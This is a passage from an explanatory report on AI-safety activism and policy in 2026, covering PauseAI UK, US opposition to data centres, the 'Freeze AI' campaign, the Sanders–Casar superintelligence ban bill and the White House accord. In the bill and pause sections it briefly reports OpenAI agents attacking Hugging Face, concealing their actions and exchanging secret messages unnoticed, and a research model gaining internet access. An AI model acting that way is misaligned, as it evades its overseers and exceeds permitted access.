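| Same period, counting half the February march | 75 to 150 | 8 months |
| February to November 2026 | 300 to 1,000 | 5 months |
| Same period, counting half the February march | 150 to 1,000 | 3 months |

Growth since mid-2025 has therefore been at least roughly as fast as the group claimed, but it has not been steady enough to extrapolate. Turnout was about the same in November 2023 and May 2024, then fell in February 2025, when Miller was busy and put less work into the event. He says attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising, which makes it a poor measure of public feeling. The November rally also followed the most publicised AI warning so far. Miller has told readers not to take the seven-month figure seriously as a specific number.

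PauseAI UK has described a future march of a million people after an AI disaster. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten more doublings, or almost six years at the claimed rate. A march that size would need an event that drew far more people than the existing trend.

### Quiet influence or public pressure

Some people who worry about AI would rather the marches did not happen. The researcher Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would fall for crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and that it "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* weighs his view against the record of experts working inside institutions, who helped create the AI Security Institute and shape parts of the EU's AI Act. That record is mixed, because President Trump revoked an American executive order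 they had helped win and the EU has delayed some of the Act's rules.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, replies that experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She accepts that violence can taint a whole movement, but points to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, yet her organisation credits the protests with drawing attention to the issue and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. The experiments on radical tactics described earlier also found that a radical group can make a moderate one look more reasonable.

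So far, there is little evidence from Britain to support Leicht's fear. ControlAI kept gaining signatures after the February march, and 63 politicians were willing to sign a letter from a protest group. These events are a weak test of that fear, however, because PauseAI forbids illegal action and its marches have been small and peaceful. Late in 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist linked to another group, Stop AI. A violent attack in London could quickly make MPs less willing to meet either British group.

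The main argument for mobilising people is that a convinced politician may still do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. They infer that briefings fail when no voters are pressing a politician to act. One conversation is weak evidence, especially when it is reported in a fundraising appeal, and a politician can use a lack of public support as a polite excuse. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong movement demanding it, though they expect AI to be harder because far more money is at stake.

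Meetings are clearly better than emails at collecting signatures, based on a rough comparison of ControlAI's own figures. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced 5 to 10 signatures, while about half of its meetings with unconvinced lawmakers produced one. But an MP who hears from dozens of constituents may give an issue more weight without signing anything, and counting signatures doesn't measure that.

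Lobbying and protest can also support each other. Miller's favourite precedent is the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support. The campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its main committee in 1787 to the law that banned the trade in 1807, which is much longer than most people in PauseAI think they have.

### The law in December 2026

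In early December 2026, Britain had no binding law specifically about frontier AI, the most advanced models. Developers had to obey general laws, such as those on data protection, but no statute required them to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, and none allowed a regulator to block a model's release. The AI Security Institute was not a regulator. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), written by a supporter of ControlAI's statement, proposed making it one.

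More established bodies were also pressing for a law. On September 14, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation and an oversight body with real powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In October, Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover.

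If ministers introduce a bill, ControlAI and PauseAI UK could plausibly claim some of the credit, because they were asking for one well before September. But ministers heard about the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning directly from the news, and either might have been enough to prompt a bill without a campaign.

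## Local opposition to data centres

Local opposition in the United States to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, led to more than 300 binding bans and moratoria between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). Over the same period, British campaigners won signatures and debates but no law. No other campaign connected with AI has had such clear results as the opposition to data centres, although many of the opponents were not worried about AI itself.

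### Why residents have leverage

Unlike training a model, building a large data centre requires permits. It also takes a great deal of electricity, often hundreds of acres of land, and usually water for cooling. Local authorities decide most permits, so even a president who wants more data centres has little control over whether they are approved. Town council members live near the site and answer to local voters when they seek re-election.

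Developers withdrew a data centre project in Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, North Carolina, after the mayor told them that the council would unanimously reject it. The project would have funded half the city's budget, but the mayor said the messages he received were "999 to one against". He told Fortune (2026) that "every person that voted for it would no longer be in office".

In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre, and in April 2026 voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out half their council over a $6 billion project. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections, but council members who have heard about Festus may still be reluctant to take the risk.

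Local disputes also weaken the free-rider problem. Noise and new power lines affect a few thousand people instead of everyone, and one resident who persuades one board member may change the result. Aton (2026) points out in *Coming to a county near you* that a company, by contrast, has to lobby hundreds of separate governments.

Residents still lose some of these fights. Common Dreams' *Finding Hope in Community Pushback Against Data Centers* reports that the planning commission backed a data centre in Colorado Springs by six votes to two, although more than 100 people spoke against it and only 15 spoke for it.

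### How a Wisconsin village turned Microsoft away

In mid-July 2025, Valerie Lancelle noticed small roadside signs about a proposed rezoning in Caledonia, a village of about 25,000 people. She looked up the agenda for the planning commission's July 28 meeting and learned that an unnamed client wanted to put a data centre on 244 acres of mostly agricultural land, according to Media Milwaukee's *Residents in Opposition*.

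Lancelle called Prescott Balch, who had recently retired after 38 years in the technology industry. Balch worked out that the seven-member village board would make the final decision, so opponents needed four votes and had about eight weeks to get them.

Lancelle organised the people who had come to the July meeting, started a petition and canvassed the neighbourhoods. The petition gathered 2,000 signatures, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Scraps 244-Acre Wisconsin Data Center After Fierce Local Pushback*. Opponents also formed a private Facebook group, which grew by word of mouth. *The new rules for killing a data center*, by Lapowsky, describes how the group's members researched each board member's job and interests, and whether any of the organisers knew them. Opponents talked about the loss of open space to board members who cared about the climate, and told those who cared about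 money that it was risky for a village to depend on a single large taxpayer.

At the public hearings, one board member had the impression that the speakers had divided up the subjects, with one covering water, another employment and another construction. The organisers handed out leaflets asking people to stay calm, because insults would not persuade anyone.

On September 23, less than a week before the planning commission voted, Microsoft revealed that it was the client. The commission approved the rezoning anyway. By then Balch was confident of three board members' votes, and a fourth member, Holly McManus, was undecided. On October 8, days before the board was due to vote, Microsoft dropped the site, citing community feedback.

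Nobody outside the company can be sure whether public anger or the risk of losing the vote decided the matter. Opponents produced both, so they deserve much of the credit either way. Without them, the rezoning would probably have passed, since the planning commission supported it even after weeks of organised criticism.

McManus regretted the outcome. She said outsiders and misinformation had made it hard to get answers, and that residents who wanted the investment were afraid to say so in public. If she was right, the village was less united than it appeared at the hearings. But in 2026 Balch ran for the board and won nearly 60 percent of the vote against a member who had seemed inclined to support the rezoning.

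Balch has since visited three states and advised groups in eight others remotely, sharing the materials he used in Caledonia. Other organisers can find instructions online. The *Data Center Opposition Playbook* offers wording for a first Facebook post and suggests roles for the first few volunteers, such as requesting public records and tracking meeting dates. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that published *How to Stop a Data Center Near You*, also has a toolkit for lobbying Congress.

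A template can spread between strangers, but people in each town still have to persuade their neighbours to turn up. Centola's experiment suggests that a neighbourhood Facebook group is good at this because its members are likely to hear the same request from several people who know one another. In Peculiar, Missouri, where opponents stopped a $1.5 billion project in 2024, the Facebook group had almost 1,000 members, equal to about a sixth of the town's population, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

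### What the national figures count

In the best-known national count, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reported at least $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects for all of 2025.

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients judge political risks to data centres. The firm sells its project-level data, so the public can't check the totals. Clients presumably want accurate data, but they have more reason to buy it when opposition looks dangerous.

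The firm defined its terms in an earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. A "blocked" project is one that the authorities refused or the developer withdrew because of local opposition. A "delayed" project has fallen behind its original timeline, but the developer is still seeking approval. The "delayed" category is broad enough that it included a $3 billion project in Midlothian, Virginia, because opponents were still looking for ways to stop it after the county had approved it.

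Only $18 billion of the $64 billion in that report was blocked, and $14 billion of the blocked total came from one Arizona project by the developer Tract. Tract withdrew the project in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby in August. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a different site as a separate project, so the $14 billion stayed in the blocked total. If residents then fought the second proposal, Data Center Watch could count much the same investment twice.

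Adding up the reports could also mean counting a long dispute more than once. The early report listed a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia, as delayed. In March 2026 an appeals court blocked the rezoning for a massive data centre in that county, according to Lapowsky. If this was the same project and the firm counted it again at the same value, it would make up almost a fifth of the $130 billion.

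Other gaps make the totals too low. The 2025 figure leaves out projects whose value is not public, and no tracker can count projects that developers never proposed because they expected local opposition.

Opposition is rarely the only cause of a delay, as Data Center Watch warns. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data centres due to open that year would be late, and blamed power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). That estimate is disputed. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centres site by site, rejected the widely repeated claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled.

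In the second quarter, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), but only to 843 in the second. Opposition may have levelled off for a time, or the first-quarter jump may partly reflect a more thorough search for groups.

Industrial Info Resources lists 2,441 American data centres, worth $2.48 trillion, that are due to start construction between 2026 and 2028. The projects in the two quarterly counts are worth about 8 percent of that amount, and many of them are only delayed.

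### State pauses and the retreat from incentives

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide data centre moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order pauses permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average use of 40,000 American homes. The pause can last up to a year while officials write rules to protect electricity customers, the grid and the environment (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul also wants developers to help pay for grid upgrades.

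Public pressure was probably not Hochul's only reason for the pause. Large projects seeking grid connections in New York would need more than 12 gigawatts between them, which would worry a governor even without protests. Seven months earlier, she had weakened the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, although it also seemed popular and also restricted powerful technology companies. A likely reason for the difference is that voters notice their electricity bills every month and seldom think about catastrophic AI risk. A temporary pause was also easier to agree to than a permanent legal duty.

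Maine's legislature had acted first, in April, when it approved an 18-month pause on new data centres above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, and they failed to override the veto. The campaign still led Maine to end its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*).

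Texas changed course more sharply. It has a reputation for welcoming business and leads the country in the value of data centres planned by the largest technology companies. By early August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections. The form of the order suggests that he was at least as worried about the power supply as about local anger.

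Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) counted New York and Texas as the only two full statewide blocks in early September. At least fifteen states had moratorium bills, but few if any were likely to pass soon. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, supported a pause while running for re-election. This carried little risk for her because the state has almost no data centres.

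State legislatures have also become less eager to attract data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), Bernard, who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, compared 308 bills from the previous few years with 473 from the 2026 legislatures. The share that offered or increased incentives fell from 32 percent to 11 percent. By the end of July, 47 of the newer measures had passed. Sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut existing incentives. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025.

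### Ballots and polls since September

On November 3, voters in towns and counties decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and the side that favoured limits won 40. The table groups the results reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial ban | Approved | 17 |
| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 |
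| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | Approved | 5 |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | Approved | 2 |
| Rezoning or other permission for data centres | Defeated | 6 |
| Non-binding statement in favour of data centres | Defeated | 7 |
| Review of large developments, including data centres | Defeated | 1 |

The last row shows the industry's only win, in Harwood, North Dakota. Nine of the 40 results against the industry were non-binding. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 40, including four from the town of Wilmington. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where a dispute is already under way, so the results do not show that American towns in general would vote against the industry at the same rate.

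Local governments kept restricting data centres after the election. On November 9, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. The next day, Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers", although it had no applications for one. In October, the Memphis council had rejected an 18-month pause in a tied vote and passed a 135-day one by seven votes to five, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) reported that California cities and counties had passed or proposed at least 26 bans, moratoria or resolutions between June and late October.

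Opposition also seems to be growing among the general public. A University of Pennsylvania survey found a 12-point rise in four months, according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*. The survey measures concern, but the council members who lost their seats are better evidence of how much the issue matters to voters, at least in those towns.

Most of the local moratoria will expire, because officials designed them to allow time to write rules. Courts also expect a pause to be reasonably short. A planning expert told Michigan Public (2026) that six months to a year is generally defensible, and one township's moratorium came too late to stop a project already under way. Developers have begun to sue, with some success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

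### Whether this is pressure about AI risk

Residents usually object to data centres because of electricity bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space, and most do not seem to be motivated by AI risk. Lancelle told Media Milwaukee that she and her neighbours were not against development, only "against development on that plot of land". Balch had made his living using data centres. After the November votes, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasised anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also cited local control and the speed of AI construction.

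Bernard calls opposition to AI as a product a common reason for fighting data centres, but found it almost absent from state bills. It is more visible in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. Congress could lift the moratorium only after passing comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers.

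National critics of AI also supply local groups with material. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, published a policy toolkit with contributions from environmental and economic justice groups (AI Now Institute, *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, 2025). Fear of extinction is much less common in these local campaigns than fear of higher bills.

Three months after withdrawing from Caledonia, Microsoft publicly promised to limit its water use, pay for its data centres' energy needs and stop seeking property tax breaks. It also gave up confidentiality agreements with local governments. A spokesperson told Lapowsky that the company had begun this work before the withdrawal. None of these promises concerns what Microsoft's AI models can do or how it tests them.

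Local campaigns could still help people who worry about AI risk. They teach thousands of residents how to organise against technology companies, and the earlier experiment on environmental messages suggests that anger about AI's use of resources can make people more pessimistic about AI in general. But not every opponent of a data centre supports AI safety laws, and some will stop campaigning once the rezoning they oppose fails.

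### Whether stopping data centres slows AI

Local opposition could slow AI development whatever its motives. Companies need enormous numbers of chips to train and run advanced models, and those chips need buildings and electricity. The largest proposed data centres are meant for this work, so restrictions on building them could substantially reduce AI capacity, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*. A county board can refuse a data centre without having to understand superintelligence. Opposing data centres therefore appeals to people who want a pause in AI development and can't get one from Congress.

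Local opposition may move projects rather than stop them. Tract found another site in Arizona within three months. In its *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview* (2025), Microsoft promised to keep working with local leaders to find a site, and it was already building nearby in Mount Pleasant. McManus thought other communities would gladly take the tax revenue. But moving takes time, and it becomes harder as more towns adopt moratoria before any developer has applied to build there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted one after Google proposed a data centre across the state line in Minnesota.

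Over time, local opposition reduces computing capacity much more if it blocks projects than if it only delays them. Suppose companies add capacity at a steady rate, and opposition makes a tenth of each year's additions arrive a year late. Total capacity then stays about five weeks behind schedule. If opposition permanently prevents that tenth, capacity falls another five weeks behind every year. Most of the project value in the first Data Center Watch report was delayed, and some of the blocked projects reappeared elsewhere, so the effect on AI so far is probably closer to that of a delay.

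Even a real shortage of computing power might not slow the development of the most advanced models, because a company could reserve its computers for training them and limit customers' use. Investment in American data centres has also kept rising, with spending in the second quarter of 2026 22 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Industrial Info Resources. Bernard doubts that studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much while the leading companies depend on expanding their computing power.

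Companies may also be able to buy off much of the opposition. A developer that pays for its own power plants and grid connections removes the complaint about electricity bills, and the White House has endorsed a voluntary pledge along these lines. Chang notes that some communities used their pauses to negotiate benefits. Such a bargain could benefit a town without slowing AI development.

Money does not always overcome local opposition. Matthews turned down money equal to half its city budget, and opponents in Caledonia wanted their farmland left alone. Places like these will probably keep refusing data centres whatever the terms. Their refusals would slow AI substantially only if developers ran out of suitable places that would accept them.

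## The 2026 campaign to freeze AI

Town councils can refuse permits for data centres, but people who want to halt AI development have to persuade Congress, the president or the companies. In the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, a coalition of American climate, labour, youth and AI safety groups demanded a national freeze. During the same months, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, six companies signed voluntary promises at the White House, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work.

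### A coalition of older groups

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded Irreplaceable, the non-profit that organised the campaign. The group launched in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to press for federal law, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). That was before Coxon's post, but the post and the reaction to it gave the group much of its material. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Coxon, his former colleague Evan Hubinger and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, all from one week in September. It also accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities.

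The campaign began with 18 partner organisations, and Irreplaceable later listed 22. They include the Sunrise Movement, which organises young climate activists, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Women's March, and Food & Water Watch, which also fights data centres. National Nurses United is the only union on the list. Only a few partners, such as Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, exist mainly because of AI. The older groups have staff, mailing lists and members who already know one another, which should make it easier to get people to act. But the list doesn't show how many of each group's members care about AI.

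The campaign's slogan is "Freeze AI Now". In the workshop invitation *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), organisers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked for a pause until there is a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". That wording doesn't specify which AI systems would stop or who would decide that the plan was good enough. A nurse worried about her job and a programmer worried about extinction can both support the demand, but legislators cannot vote on it without those details.

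Humans in Control has a slower strategy. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, has run it since August. Its paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit their own teams, mainly in states that vote early in presidential primaries. The group hopes the president elected in 2028 will act on AI in early 2029. In the long term, it wants an international agreement banning the development of superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. It acknowledges that grassroots pressure alone would not produce such an agreement, and that it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay involved.

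### Disagreements inside the coalition

People who distrust AI companies are often suspicious of each other's reasons. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, written after a protest in March, describes some of these conflicts. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, said that Senator Sanders's talk of human survival was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some on the left think AI companies exaggerate how fast the technology is improving, while AI safety advocates are alarmed by the prospect of rapid improvement. Unions have also tended to seek contract limits on AI, as Hollywood writers and actors did in 2023, rather than a halt to its development.

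Opponents of data centres complain about water use more than almost anything else, but some AI safety advocates think the complaint is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI agrees with them. The two camps have also backed rival candidates. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina, a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders.

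Humans in Control describes itself as cross-partisan, but most of the walkout's partners are progressive groups, and one is called Schools Drop ICE, a reference to the federal immigration agency. These partnerships could put off Republicans, even though most of them told pollsters in the spring that AI was advancing too quickly.

These disagreements would matter most if a freeze began, because the members would then have to agree on what should end it. Strong job protections might satisfy a union but would not reassure someone who fears losing control of superintelligence.

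### Hunger strikes, blockades and a threat

The AI safety groups also differ in their tactics. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the March protest, and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. They wanted Google to promise to stop releasing models if every other company did the same. They ended the strike for health reasons after two and a half weeks. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part, and he replied "I think so". Trazzi considers the strike a success. It may well have helped draw journalists' attention to the question, but Hassabis's answer did not commit Google to anything.

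Stop AI, a separate group despite the similar name, uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down those offices over an alleged threat from a former member of the group. Stop AI said that he had renounced nonviolence and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

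Research on earlier movements suggests that a blockade can reduce support for the group behind it while making its moderate allies look more reasonable. But if someone threatens to kill or injure people, officials could use the threat to discredit every group that wants a pause. President Trump had already called people who warn about AI's harms "treasonous", according to *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (Walker, 2026).

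### How many people took part

The coalition called a national walkout for Tuesday, October 20. Two days earlier, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported plans for a "mass walkout" in the area. KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. That figure probably came from the organisers, since a local newsroom is unlikely to have checked every rally.

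Reporters on the spot counted small crowds. KQED found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. If each of the 50 places had drawn between 25 and 50 people, the national total would have been 1,250 to 2,500. Two sites are too few for a reliable estimate, and a large rally in New York City or Los Angeles could make the total much higher.

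Trazzi's march in San Francisco on March 21 drew about 200 people, roughly eight times as many as the October rally there, even though Coxon's post had made the danger far better known by October. The two events are only roughly comparable, because the march was on a Saturday, while the walkout was on a working day and divided people among many sites. The lower turnout in October suggests that few of the people who saw the September warnings were ready to leave work or class over them, but it doesn't show that interest had fallen.

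Irreplaceable compares the walkout to June 12, 1982, when a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. It says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The superpowers did not agree to eliminate their medium-range missiles until 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, so the march was at most one of several causes. The march also took place on a Saturday, when more people are free to attend.

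The next national event, on November 14, consisted of talks rather than marches. Humans in Control asked volunteers to speak about AI risk in their own towns, under the name "AI Reality Check". The number of audience members who later joined a local team would be a more useful measure than attendance, which would be a poor measure of protest.

A much larger number appeared in a September 16 Scripps News headline, *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). The story featured Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's best-known petition on the subject, the Superintelligence Statement, fell far short of a million signatures. In opinion polls, roughly 8 in 10 American adults, or some 200 million people, wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The headline is therefore believable as a description of public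 opinion, but it is not evidence that millions signed anything.

Smaller petitions show how much harder it is to get people to act. A supporter of the Sanders bill created one on the messaging service Resistbot two days after Coxon's post. It had 271 signatures towards a goal of 500 (Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). It was one person's effort rather than the coalition's, so its failure is weak evidence of what a well-funded petition could achieve.

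### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote the bill that comes closest to the coalition's demand. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new government department had written safety rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

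The first definition is broader than the usual one because an AI would only have to match people at many tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities. A strict regulator might therefore decide that the permanent ban covered a product already on sale. The Resistbot petition acknowledges that the definition is contested, but cites computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that many laws need experts to interpret their boundaries.

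The pause would cover AI systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would start immediately and end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). How long that would take is uncertain, because Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and writing lenient rules.

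The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have cabinet rank and a scientific advisory board. Companies would need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. The department would also monitor AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

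Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving people, modifying their own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is much milder. The difference matters because some models already deceive people. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, tried to hide what they were doing.

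People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. The United States would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and could use export controls to stop other countries from building it.

### Planned before the September posts

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to him. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, was published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, gives September 3 as the date of introduction, but the sponsors had not yet released the full text by then. They introduced the bill on September 23.

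They cited the July incident as their reason. According to the announcement, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had sent one another secret messages, and the company had taken nearly two weeks to notice. The same day, two other members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

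Sanders had also wanted a pause well before July. On March 25, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data centre construction, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* called "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The July incident probably explains the later bill's timing and its added ban on superintelligence better than it explains his interest in a pause.

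The September posts helped people campaign for the bill. Before the sponsors introduced it, Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* offered supporters a ready-made letter to Congress that opened with Hubinger's estimate of the risk. The letter gave readers a practical step to take, which Coxon's thread had not. The group's introduction to the letter attributed the estimate to "top AI scientists", although the letter attributed it to one person. Several employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)).

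Food & Water Watch's *Congress* lists the bill as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Some people who share the sponsors' fears also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people object to an American pause without an international agreement.

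The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. The Democratic majorities elected in November could give it a hearing, but Trump could veto it, and many Democrats might prefer a less drastic law.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. He called it "morally binding", but no law requires the companies to keep their promises. On December 3 the White House set deadlines for two of those promises. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

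The accord's promise of outside auditors still goes further than California's SB 53. But California can fine a company that breaks its law, whereas the only risks of abandoning the accord are embarrassment and displeasing the president.

Trump presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", he told reporters. Walker reports that when one of them asked who should be responsible if an AI agent committed a crime, Trump did not answer and said instead that the government now called the technology "super intelligence". A week earlier, at the United Nations, he had repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he kept to this position after his summit with President Xi.

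Critics called self-regulation inadequate. Casar had said days earlier that letting companies set safeguards by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders's office had listed earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards, and said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. The office evidently did not count a two-week pause of some training that OpenAI had announced in August.

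### What prompted the accord

The order of events helps to narrow down the causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The public learns that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Irreplaceable launches |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses its most capable models |
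| September 29 | Trump announces the accord |
| October 20 | The coalition holds its walkout |
| November 3 | Midterm elections |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model |

The walkout cannot have caused the accord, which came three weeks earlier. General alarm about AI is a more plausible cause. Trump's administration had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI companies, and it was unlikely to ask those companies for safety promises unless something had changed. By late September it faced the July attack, Coxon's post, public calls by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk for more oversight, and an election five weeks away.

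Trump did not credit the public for the accord. He said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. They also had their own reasons to sign, since a voluntary accord is less burdensome than a law and may make one seem unnecessary. Governments can also obtain such promises without a protest movement. In July 2023 President Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, four of which also signed the 2026 accord.

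Without the public alarm, Trump would probably have done less or waited longer. The organised campaign for a freeze deserves little of the credit. Under the accord, the companies agreed to more checks on their work but not to stop it, and this may have made the campaign's work harder by giving officials action they can cite.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It would probably have stopped even without public pressure, since continuing could have led to a second attack like the one in July. The pause began 12 days after Coxon's post, but OpenAI had also paused some training in August, before Coxon was publicly known, and both pauses followed failures or concerns inside the company.

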